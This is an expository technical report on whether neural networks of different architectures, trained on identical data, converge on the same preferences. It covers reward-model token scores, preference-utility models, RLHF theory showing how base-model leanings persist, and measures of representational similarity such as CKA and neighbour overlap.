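# Whether different neural architectures trained on identical data converge on the same preferences

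## The question and the concepts it needs

By the end of training, many neural networks favour some answers, tasks or outcomes over others. How far the training data determines those preferences is an open question. The network's design, the random numbers from which training began and whatever the network had learned earlier might also matter. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied ten reward models, which are networks that take a prompt and a response and return a single number for how good the response is. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every entry in its vocabulary as the answer. Two of the ten came from the same developer but were built on different language models. The one built on Google's Gemma 2 gave its highest scores to variants of "love",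 while the one built on Meta's Llama 3.2 scored "freedom" highest.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) that the developer had trained both on the same preference data. That data alone therefore does not explain why they differ. The difference could come from the two models the developer started with, their sizes, or chance, and we need some terms to distinguish these explanations.

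### Architectures

A network's architecture is its design, which specifies which numbers the network combines with each other and in what order. Training sets the weights, the adjustable numbers inside that design. Convolutional networks, long the usual choice for images, slide small filters across a picture, so the same weights respond to an edge wherever it appears.

Most language models are transformers. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and use an operation called attention to update each token's internal state with a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it. This requires keeping a record of every earlier token, so memory use grows with the length of the text.

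State-space models such as Mamba avoid that growth by keeping a state of fixed size, which they update at each token. According to *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), the second version of Mamba computes the new state by multiplying the old one by a factor between 0 and 1 and adding a contribution from the current token. A fixed-size state loses detail, and *Characterizing State Space Model and Hybrid Language Model Performance with Long Context* (2025) notes that pure state-space models do worse than transformers at retrieving precise information. Hybrid models combine attention with fixed-state layers, either by alternating the two or by running them side by side within a layer.

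The designs differ in what they can compute as well as in efficiency. Lahoti and colleagues found that Mamba-2 did no better than random guessing on arithmetic tasks that Mamba-3 solved almost perfectly. But this is a difference in skill, and it is not obvious how changing a recurrence would affect a model's preferences about love and freedom.

### Training stages

A modern language model is trained in several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that the largest Llama 3 model was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens. A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model further on prompts paired with good responses.

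The next stage is preference tuning. People, or sometimes other models, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and these labelled pairs are the preference data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on the pairs, usually starting from an existing language model, and then adjust the chat model by reinforcement learning until its responses score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and raises the probability of the better responses directly.

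RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the model it started with, and this has a consequence that one can write down. In the ideal solution, which Christian and colleagues set out in their 2026 paper,

P_tuned(response) ∝ P_start(response) × exp(β × reward),

where β sets how strongly the reward counts against the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives "freedom" twice the probability of "love", and the reward model scores the two words equally. The tuned model will still give "freedom" twice the probability. The starting model never drops out of the formula.

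Here, "base model" means whatever model a given round of tuning starts from, though many people reserve the term for a model that has only been pretrained. In the case of "love" and "freedom", both base models had already gone through instruction tuning, so they had long separate histories before they were trained on the shared preference data.

### Preferences, and how to recover them from choices

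In this report, a preference is a stable disposition to choose or rate one option above another. This definition is close to the one in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), and like that one it takes no position on whether a model experiences anything. Stability matters because some models tend to pick whichever option is listed first, and an experimenter who always listed the options in the same order would mistake that habit for a preference. Researchers therefore shuffle or swap the order.

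Preferences are also narrower than values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define "values" and use preferences as a substitute. That seems risky here, because a high score for "freedom" on one prompt is a preference, while calling the model individualistic is a much larger claim that would need evidence from many prompts.

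Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which people show through choices that have consequences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, mainly measure stated preferences. They describe two states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and ask the model to choose by replying "A" or "B". Wang and colleagues instead offer a model two tasks and require it to carry out the one it picks.

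Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between stated and revealed preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) counts the decisions a model makes in detailed hypothetical scenarios as revealed preferences, and compares them with the principles the model endorses in the abstract. Wang and colleagues object that a trolley scenario is still hypothetical, and that the model has no reason to think it is facing an actual choice. Their stricter usage seems better, because under the looser one a revealed preference can be just a stated preference about a more detailed scenario.

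The measured gap between the preferences a model states and the choices it makes in concrete scenarios also depends on whether it can answer neutrally. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), letting models answer neutrally when stating preferences substantially raised the correlation with their forced choices in scenarios, because it filtered out comparisons where the preference was weak. Allowing neutral answers in the scenarios as well pushed the correlation to around zero or below, since many models kept selecting "Depends" or "Equal Preference".

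Once the choices are in, researchers turn them into numbers. If a model's preferences are complete (it can compare any two options) and transitive (if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z), then some utility function u gives every option a number that matches the ranking. Real choices are noisy, so the usual tools predict probabilities instead. The Bradley-Terry model is the simplest:

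P(x over y) = sigmoid(u(x) − u(y)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal utilities give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards one as the gap widens. Reward models typically learn their scores through this same formula, with training adjusting the scores until the responses people preferred are the probable winners. For the Llama-based model from the opening case, Christian and colleagues list a score of 3.359 for "freedom" and 2.281 for "love". The gap is 1.078, and sigmoid(1.078) is about 0.75, so "freedom" should beat "love" in roughly three comparisons out of four. But the same model gives "LOVE", in capitals, a score of 3.250. Against that version "freedom" wins only about 53% of the time, a narrow margin that a ranking alone would not show.

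This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, so raw scores from two reward models are not comparable. Across the tokens that all ten models shared, the average score was about −30 in one Gemma-based model and about +17 in a Llama-based one, but we can't infer what either model prefers from these averages alone. We can compare rankings and the gaps between scores. Wang and colleagues express these gaps on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 600-point lead corresponds to a 97% chance of winning.

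Mazeika and colleagues use a variant named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Here the utility of an option is a random draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². If the draws are independent, then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The extra parameter lets a model be firm about some options and erratic about others. With means one unit apart and variances of 0.5 each, x wins 84% of the time. Raise both variances to 2 and the figure falls to 69%, though the means have not moved.

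Neither formula can fit circular choices, where a model reliably picks x over y, y over z and z over x. A poor fit therefore suggests that the choices do not reflect a single underlying order, in which case there may be little to compare with another model's preferences.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that neural networks converge may mean that the networks represent the world similarly, behave similarly, or have similar preferences. People often cite evidence for one of these as support for another, but that inference is unreliable.

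A representation is the pattern of internal activations that a network produces for an input. Researchers measure the representational similarity of two networks by checking whether both place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart. Suppose a reward model's last step multiplies the representation by a list of weights to compute the reward, and a copy of the model has the sign of every weight in that step flipped. The two models have identical representations of every input, so any measure of representational similarity will give them a perfect score, but the copy ranks the inputs in the reverse order. The example is artificial, but in ordinary networks too, preferences depend on how later layers use a representation as well as on what it encodes.

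Two models can behave alike in the ways that tests record and still have different preferences. Two assistants might alphabetize lists and compose metaphors equally well on request, but when offered a choice, one might take the lists and the other the metaphors. Wang and colleagues give their models options because a model that does tedious work when told to may still choose less of it when it can.

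If a preference is a disposition to choose, then two models that behaved alike in every possible situation would have the same preferences. But no test covers every situation, and a benchmark covers very few, so models that score alike on one may still have different preferences. Machine-learning researchers call a related pattern "model multiplicity", a term Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas introduced in 2022 for models that perform about equally well on some measure but differ in their internals or individual answers. Christian and colleagues describe their 2026 results partly as model multiplicity, because their reward models score similarly on a standard benchmark but rank words about human values differently.

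### What can differ between two models

Models can differ in architecture, size, pretraining data, instruction tuning, preference data, training objective and random seed, which fixes the initial weights and typically the order of the training examples. A matched comparison changes one of these factors and holds the others fixed. Such comparisons are rare for language models because pretraining is expensive and most researchers have to work with whatever models companies release.

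The table shows what each main kind of study lets vary. It has no column for the seed because the seed differs in nearly every row. Two architectures cannot share initial weights, so a careful comparison needs several runs of each to show that the architectures differ more from each other than runs of the same architecture do.

| Kind of study | Architecture | Pretraining data | Instruction tuning | Preference data |
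|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks retrained on fixed data | same or varies | same | same or none | same or none |
| Language models of different design trained on the same text | varies | same | same or none | same or none |
| Internal representations compared across published networks | usually varies | usually varies | varies or none | varies or none |
| Different base models tuned on the same preference data | varies, often slightly | varies | usually varies | same |
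| Surveys of deployed models | varies | varies | varies | varies |

The "love" and "freedom" case belongs in the fourth row. It is only a weak comparison of architectures, because Llama 3 and Gemma 2 are both transformers. The Llama Team describes a standard design with small modifications and credits its gains mainly to better data and larger scale. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) describes a model that alternates layers that attend to the whole text with layers that attend only to a window of 4,096 tokens, along with some further adjustments.

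The differences in training are larger. Meta pretrained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens of multilingual text. Google used 13 trillion tokens, mostly English, for its largest Gemma 2 model and only 2 trillion for the smallest, the size in the opening case. It also trained the two smaller Gemma models by distillation, which teaches a model to match the probabilities a larger model assigns to each possible next token. Ordinary pretraining uses only the token that actually came next. The vocabularies differ too, with about 256,000 entries for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama. After pretraining, Google applied instruction tuning and RLHF and then averaged several versions of the model, while Meta combined instruction tuning with DPO over several rounds. Any of these differences could cause a gap between a Llama model and a Gemma model, so architecture is not the obvious explanation.

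Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to a matched comparison in *Olmo Hybrid*. They started from Olmo 3, an open transformer with about seven billion parameters, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with recurrent ones. They kept the training setup as close to the original as they could, but changed a few settings, such as the number of heads per layer and the batch size in a later phase of training. They compared the two models on knowledge, mathematics, code and the handling of long documents, but did not test either model's preferences.

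## Theoretical reasons to expect convergence or divergence

Few studies have compared the preferences of different architectures trained on identical data, so researchers base many of their expectations on theory. Most of that theory is about representations, and applying it to preferences requires a further argument.

### Three pressures towards convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for convergence. It proposes that networks trained with different objectives, and even on different kinds of data such as images and text, are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of objects. In the analogy, the training data are the shadows and networks recover the objects behind them. The paper suggests three pressures that could produce this convergence.

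One reason to expect convergence is the number of tasks a network must perform. Every extra task or training example rules out some representations, so fewer are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten. Predicting the next token involves a great many tasks, since continuing a sum takes arithmetic and continuing a travel guide takes geography. The argument assumes that the tasks draw on a common structure. Huh and colleagues accept that a system for predicting protein structures and one for keeping a car in its lane might share very little, and that specialised shortcuts could become more attractive if energy or computing power ran short. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues instead that limited energy could bring networks closer together by suppressing activity that the tasks do not need. The argument also has a gap, because a smaller set of solutions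 can still contain two that are very different.

Larger networks may also be more likely to converge. Two small networks may be unable to express the best representation and can settle on different approximations to it, while two large networks can both express it and should therefore both reach it. This assumes that a single best representation exists, that the data are sufficient to identify it, and that training finds it. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the last assumption. In its experiment, the two networks in each of 20 pairs had different training histories, then shared a final training phase. After 10,000 updates in that phase, the average accuracies for the two histories were 98.6% and 98.5%, but the paired networks still disagreed on 2.74% of predictions and their representations differed.

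The remaining pressure towards convergence is a bias towards simple solutions. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks favour simple fits to the data, and that this bias gets stronger with size. It could therefore offset the wider range of solutions available to larger networks. But the bias will bring different architectures together only if roughly the same functions are simple for each of them. A convolutional network reuses its filters across a picture, while a network without such filters has to learn a shape separately for each position, so a function that is simple for one may be complicated for the other.

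Huh and colleagues also work out an idealised case in which convergence is exact. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and every kind of observation is a one-to-one function of the event, so pixels and words carry the same information. A contrastive learner is trained to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. At its optimum, the similarity (dot product) between its representations of a and b equals, up to a constant,

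log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

which is called pointwise mutual information. If two events occur together four times as often as chance would predict, this is log 4. One-to-one observations preserve these probabilities, so a learner that sees only images and one that sees only text arrive at the same similarities.

Real observations lose information. Huh and colleagues give the counterexample of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, drop the one-to-one assumption. They generated synthetic languages from grammars that share their upper, more abstract rules but differ in the lower rules that govern surface form. Transformers with the same architecture, trained separately on two such languages, were most similar in their middle layers, which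 encode the shared abstract content. The similarity was never perfect, because predicting the next token still requires surface details, and it weakened as the languages shared fewer rules.

### Theorems about networks that solve the same task

Results are stronger when the data are identical. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) starts with two networks whose final layers already match up to an affine map, meaning that a linear transformation plus a shift turns one network's activations into the other's. It proves that if the task is hard enough and neither network has redundant units, the individual units in each earlier layer correspond one to one, apart from rescaling. Roughly, each unit bends its input at a particular place, and if the two networks bent theirs at different places, their outputs would no longer match. The difficulty of the task depends on the smallest number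 of nonlinear units that a layer needs to reach a given loss.

The theorem has exceptions, but they make up a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. Training does not sample that space evenly, so it could favour the exceptions, although Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason to think so. They also leave open whether real networks have redundant units. Because the theorems compare networks with similar layered designs, they are more relevant to differences in seed and size than to differences between architectures such as transformers and state-space models.

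*The Indra Representation Hypothesis for Multimodal Alignment* (2026) describes a related proof by Roeder and colleagues that if two models in a wide class compute the same function, a linear map converts one's representations into the other's. The class includes models that generate text token by token.

Both results assume that two models' outputs agree and derive that their internals agree too. For preferences, the dispute is over whether the outputs agree. The theorems do not rule out two models matching on inputs like their training data and differing on others.

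### Data that fit more than one preference

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes a deep learning system by its architecture, its data, its task and its learning rule, which includes the initial weights. Giving two networks identical data fixes only one of these four. Infinitely many functions fit any finite dataset but differ on new inputs, and a network's inductive bias determines which one it learns.

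Preference data have the same problem. Suppose people compare answers to factual questions, and in every labelled pair the preferred answer is both correct and detailed while the rejected one is neither. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let d be 1 for a detailed answer and 0 otherwise. Here are two possible reward functions:

r₁ = 2c  and  r₂ = 2d.

On every labelled pair, both r₁ and r₂ score the preferred answer 2 and the rejected answer 0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, both predict the human label with probability sigmoid(2), about 0.88, so their training loss is identical. On a new pair with a correct one-line answer and a detailed but wrong answer, r₁ assigns probability 0.88 to the correct answer being preferred, while r₂ assigns that probability to the wrong one. A third function, c + d, fits the labels just as well but gives the two new answers equal scores.

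If the correct answer in every training pair is also the more detailed one, ten million more such pairs would not show which quality is preferred, whereas a modest number of pairs that separate the two would. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data, but it is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same outcomes. Adding ten to every score is harmless, for example, but confusing correctness with detail is not, and the same kind of ambiguity can leave a trained agent pursuing the wrong goal.

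Gaps in coverage are unavoidable in practice. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), even well-resourced projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgments, a tiny fraction of what it would take to cover the variation across users and contexts. As expected, *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that 25 reward models performed about equally well on data like their training data but diverged on other data. Two reward models from different pretraining seeds agreed substantially less than two from the same seed, so reward models can disagree even when they share an architecture.

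Infinitely many functions fit any finite set of preference data, but this does not by itself imply that networks trained on the same data will diverge. The same is true of labelled photographs, yet separately trained image classifiers mostly agree on new photographs. Convergence depends on whether the networks share an inductive bias, and for preferences that may depend heavily on the base model. If the preferred answers in the training data are both more detailed and more correct, a network that knows little will probably learn to prefer detail more easily, because detail is visible on the surface of the text. A model that already represents whether a statement is true might learn to prefer correctness just as easily.

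### Which similarities recur across training runs

The training procedure and the objective can also select among solutions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove this in *From Plato to Aristotle* for two models simple enough to analyse exactly.

The first is a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input x into a shorter list of numbers Ex and then reconstructs it as WEx, where E and W are matrices of weights. One can transform the compressed representation by any invertible matrix V and have W undo the change:

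(WV⁻¹)(VE)x = WEx.

The reconstruction is the same, so no amount of data can determine V. Shi and colleagues show that the training procedure constrains it. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the matrix EEᵀ − WᵀW keeps its initial value. The random starting weights therefore permanently affect how far the representation stretches in each direction, and two runs almost surely end up with different distances between inputs. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, removes this difference. In their experiments without weight decay or another constraint, none of the 48 pairs of runs at each finite sample size agreed on distances. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably once the sample reached 4,096.

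The other theorem concerns an idealised contrastive model trained with two different objectives. As the data grow, the two learners converge on the same order for all distances, such as whether a is closer to b than to c. The distances themselves never match, because one objective stretches the scale unevenly relative to the other. Two learners with the same objective converge on both the order and the distances. Even in this small model, exact agreement on the order took a lot of data, and 94 of 96 pairs had reached it at about 17 billion examples.

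These results transferred poorly to image networks outside the theorems' assumptions. At 500,000 images, all 64 pairs trained with different contrastive objectives disagreed even about which inputs were nearest neighbours, although the theorem suggests they should agree. Shi and colleagues also predicted that networks trained without weight decay would not reliably agree on neighbours, but at 250,000 images all 96 pairs did. Weight decay did make runs agree on distances, as the theory implies. The theorems show that procedure and objective can matter, but they are not yet a good guide to how much they matter in a particular network.

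Stretching a representation leaves the autoencoder's output unchanged, so it might seem irrelevant to preferences. It can matter once someone trains a new output on top of the representation. Take the correct and detailed answers again, and suppose that network A represents an answer as (2c, d) and network B represents it as (c, 2d). A linear map converts either representation into the other exactly. Now fit a reward to each network from the same labelled pairs, using the smallest weights that produce a gap of 2. The results are

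r_A = 1.6c + 0.4d  and  r_B = 0.4c + 1.6d.

On the new pair, r_A favours the correct answer with probability 0.77, and r_B favours the detailed but wrong one with the same probability. This is a toy case, and developers usually adjust much more of a reward model than its last layer. Still, the two networks encode the same information and learn from the same preference data, but end up with opposite preferences on this pair.

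### Whether data can fix values

This section has so far treated preferences as another function for a network to learn. A more basic objection to expecting them to converge is that they lack what makes representations converge.

Two networks that forecast the weather become more alike as they improve because the training loss penalises each one for predictions that don't match the actual weather. Training can't correct a preference for freedom over love in the same way, because no comparable fact makes that preference wrong. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis applies a similar idea to artificial agents, holding that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. On this view, greater scale doesn't make preferences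 converge, since even a model with a complete and accurate picture of the world could use it to promote love, freedom, or neither.

One argument for convergence is that language models learn from human text rather than directly from the world, and human text is full of evaluations. People write that a meal was disgusting, that a betrayal was shameful or that a rescue was heroic. A network trained to predict text has to learn these patterns whether or not the evaluations are true. Praise for rescuers is a regularity in the data, just as the melting of ice is, and a network that misses it will have a higher loss. The argument therefore does not require that moral facts exist, only that the people who wrote the text widely agree.

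In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) lend some support to the idea that networks trained on the same data will converge on preferences, although their subject is meaning rather than values. They reject the idea that shared representations reveal a fundamental level of reality, and raise the possibility that these representations reflect the biological, environmental and cultural conditions under which humans produce all the available data. If that is right, networks could well converge on common human evaluations too, but only as far as human data extends. *Representing Beauty* (2025) already builds on the convergence hypothesis in an account of beauty.

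In a model that has only been pretrained, a stated preference is just a higher probability of continuing the text one way than another. Two such models that had learned the distribution of the same text perfectly would complete "the greatest thing ever is" with the same probabilities, whatever their architectures. Huh and colleagues similarly conclude that larger models should reflect the biases in their data more accurately and exaggerate them less.

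Theory gives good reason to expect that models trained on the same text will learn much the same things about human values, and will give similar answers where relevant text is plentiful. It gives much less reason to expect tuned assistants to share preferences about unfamiliar choices. People disagree, so a good predictor learns to continue texts with different outlooks, such as a love poem and a libertarian manifesto. Knowing who values what does not determine which outlook the model will express as an assistant. Developers settle that in later training, with far less data. Many of an assistant's choices, such as which of two tasks to carry out, also have few precedents in human text.

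### Why a starting model's leanings can survive tuning

If two base models do differ, tuning them on the same reward may not remove the difference. The earlier formula for the ideal tuned model implies this, and its derivation shows where the base model enters. For a given prompt, RLHF looks for the distribution π over responses y that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_base(y) ).

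The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. Add a Lagrange multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

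r(y) − (1/β) [ log( π(y) / π_base(y) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π_base(y) + β r(y) + constant, which is the earlier formula in logarithms:

π_r(y) ∝ π_base(y) exp(β r(y)).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reaches the same formula by rewriting the objective as a KL divergence from π to π_r, which is zero only when the two are identical, so there is just one optimum. (In that paper β is the strength of the penalty, the inverse of its meaning here.)

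Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes the constant:

π_r(y₁) / π_r(y₂) = [ π_base(y₁) / π_base(y₂) ] × exp( β [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] ).

The reward multiplies the odds by a factor that does not depend on the base model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses this relation to trace how a systematic bias in human labels reaches the tuned model. The same relation also determines what happens to differences between base models. Suppose "Freedom" and "Love" are the only possible answers, and the same reward doubles the odds of Love for both models. Then β times the difference in reward between the two answers is log 2, about 0.69.

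| Model | Freedom | Love | Odds of Freedom against Love |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Base B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| A after tuning | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| B after tuning | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.125 |

A's odds of saying Freedom are six times B's both before tuning (1.5 / 0.25) and after it (0.75 / 0.125). The reward has moved both models towards Love and changed A's most likely answer, but it has not changed the odds ratio between the models.

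An odds ratio can make a difference in behaviour look bigger than it is. The ratio here stayed at 6, but the gap between A's and B's probabilities of saying Freedom shrank from 40 percentage points to about 32. If the reward had multiplied the odds of Love by 100, A would say Freedom about 1.5% of the time and B about 0.25%, a difference few users would notice even though the ratio would still be 6. Inherited leanings should be most visible where the reward barely favours one answer over another. That plausibly includes many questions about values, because raters disagree about them or never see them.

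*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats this dependence on the base model as a defect. With β = 1, the reward model in the example gives Love a probability of 2/3, but after tuning A gives it 0.57 and B gives it 0.89. A tuned model matches the reward model's preference only if its base model started at even odds. Replacing the KL divergence with another divergence does not solve the problem, so the paper proposes a different kind of regularisation that provably does.

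The constant odds ratio depends on several conditions, including the KL penalty. Without the penalty, maximising expected reward puts all the probability on the best answer, and both models would always say Love. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this collapse to the objective itself, which the KL penalty only counteracts. In practice, the base model may still matter without a penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends towards the solutions closest to the base model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes reinforcement learning's advantage to the use of the model's own outputs rather than to the KL penalty. Both papers are about forgetting earlier abilities, so applying their findings to preferences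 is natural but speculative.

Real optimisation is also imperfect. The derivation lets each probability vary freely, but a network changes many of them at once through shared weights. Training cannot reinforce an answer the model never produces. These failures could widen or narrow the gap between two models.

Finally, the models must share a reward. If a developer trains a separate reward model from each base, the reward models may score the same words differently. Suppose A's reward model scores Freedom and Love equally, while B's still doubles the odds of Love. A's odds of Freedom over Love stay at 1.5, B's fall to 0.125, and the ratio between them rises from 6 to 12. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit leanings from the models they are built on, so shared preference data do not guarantee a shared reward.

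## What comparisons of internal representations have found

Researchers have compared the representations of neural networks far more often than their preferences, partly because comparing representations requires only two trained networks and a shared set of inputs. Since 2024, several groups have made such comparisons to test whether representations converge as the networks get larger. These groups often used the same models and test set but reached conflicting conclusions, mostly because they measured similarity differently.

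### How to score similarity

The usual measures compare how similar the representations of different inputs are within each network, such as whether both networks represent a kitten more like a cat than like a puppy. Comparing activations unit by unit does not work well, because one network may have 768 units in a layer and another 4,096. Even when two networks are the same size, there is no reason to expect the tenth unit in each to represent the same thing.

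Centered kernel alignment (CKA) combines all of these relations into one score. Take n inputs and record one layer of each network. This gives a table X for one network, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and a table Y for the other. Subtract the mean from every column. Then take the dot product of every pair of rows in X, which is large when the network represents the two inputs similarly, and do the same for Y. Each network now has an n-by-n table of similarities, however many units it has. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. An equivalent formula avoids building the large tables:

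CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖ ),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or enlarging it uniformly leaves the score unchanged, but stretching it more in one direction than another does not.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores most of the distances. For each input i, find the k inputs closest to it in network A, a set called N_A(i), and the k closest in network B. Count the inputs that appear in both sets, divide by k, and average over all n inputs:

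overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

If the two networks were unrelated, each of A's k neighbours would appear in B's set with probability k/(n−1), so the expected overlap would also be k/(n−1), or about 0.01 when k = 10 and n = 1,000.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose three networks each represent a kitten, a cat, a puppy and a dog with two numbers, one for species and one for age. Network A uses ±3 for species and ±2 for age, and Network B uses ±6 and ±1, so both place the kitten nearest the cat. Network C uses ±2 and ±3, which places the kitten nearest the puppy.

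| Pair | CKA | Neighbour overlap (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.92 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.74 | 0 |

A CKA of 0.74 sounds like substantial agreement, yet A and C have different nearest neighbours for every picture.

That 0.74 is also less impressive than it looks, because CKA has a chance level too. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the inputs:

chance CKA = √(D_A × D_B) / (n−1),

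where D is a network's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its activations vary. For A and C, this comes to 0.58. With 1,001 inputs and an effective dimension of 100 in both networks it is 0.1, and with an effective dimension of 500 it is 0.5. The chance level of neighbour overlap depends only on k and n, which the experimenter chooses, whereas that of CKA also depends on the networks.

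### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Some early comparisons kept the architecture and the data the same and changed only the random starting weights. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four convolutional networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All four classified with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each unit in one network, the researchers found the unit in another whose activations correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, these correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. The two networks shared a core of features, but each also had some with no close counterpart in the other.

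A network may also spread a feature over several units, which a one-to-one search would miss. Wang, Hu and colleagues therefore looked for matching groups of units in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018). Two groups match if a linear combination of the activations in one can approximately reproduce the activations of each unit in the other, and vice versa. Even by this more flexible test, most convolutional layers had little in common between networks trained from different starting weights.

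Both methods set a strict test, matching individual units or small groups of them, so the same networks could still score high on CKA or neighbour overlap. But the results support the earlier point that comparing architectures requires several runs of each.

### The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis

Huh and colleagues supported their Platonic Representation Hypothesis with theoretical arguments and two experiments. In one experiment, they compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and training data. They grouped the models by how well they transferred to a standard set of new visual tasks, then measured neighbour overlap between the models in each group on photographs of places. The better the models in a group transferred, the more alike their representations were.

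The other experiment compared vision models given pictures from Wikipedia with language models given the pictures' captions. Overlap is high if the pictures nearest to a given picture also have the captions nearest to its caption. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and k = 10, and reported the best score over all combinations of layers for each pair of models. Language models that predicted text better had higher overlap with vision models and also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

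The highest score was 0.16, about 16 times the chance level, but at that score the two models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences. Some of the gap probably reflects information missing from the captions, because more detailed captions raised the score.

Only the test inputs were held fixed in these comparisons. The networks learned from different data, and in some cases different kinds of data, so their similarity suggests that convergence does not require identical data. But the contribution of architecture remains unknown. One result partly isolates the effect of training. CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures together with their captions, had higher overlap with language models than other vision models did, and the overlap fell after further training on image classification. Because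 this further training started from the same network, the fall reflects what the network learned rather than a different design.

### Scores that rise with width and depth

A rise in similarity with model size is evidence of convergence only if size does not raise the score by itself. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways it does.

Wider layers, which have more units, can have a higher effective dimension and therefore a higher CKA by chance. This matters for the Wikipedia test because some layers had eight times as many units as there were test items. Depth can also raise the result if researchers report the best score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks produce 144 scores and two 48-layer networks produce 2,304, and the best of many chance scores tends to be higher than the best of a few. When Gröger and colleagues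 generated random, unrelated "layers", the best CKA rose steadily as they added more of them.

Their remedy is to calibrate each score against shuffled pairings. They shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, and repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles give a distribution of scores for models with no real correspondence. With τ as roughly the 95th percentile of that distribution, the calibrated score is

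calibrated = max( (observed − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ).

An observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20. A score below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. Before calibration, CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. Calibration reduced that to 0.45, and other global measures also lost most of their trend, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models agreed on which items were close together but not on how close. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods and not on a shared global geometry.

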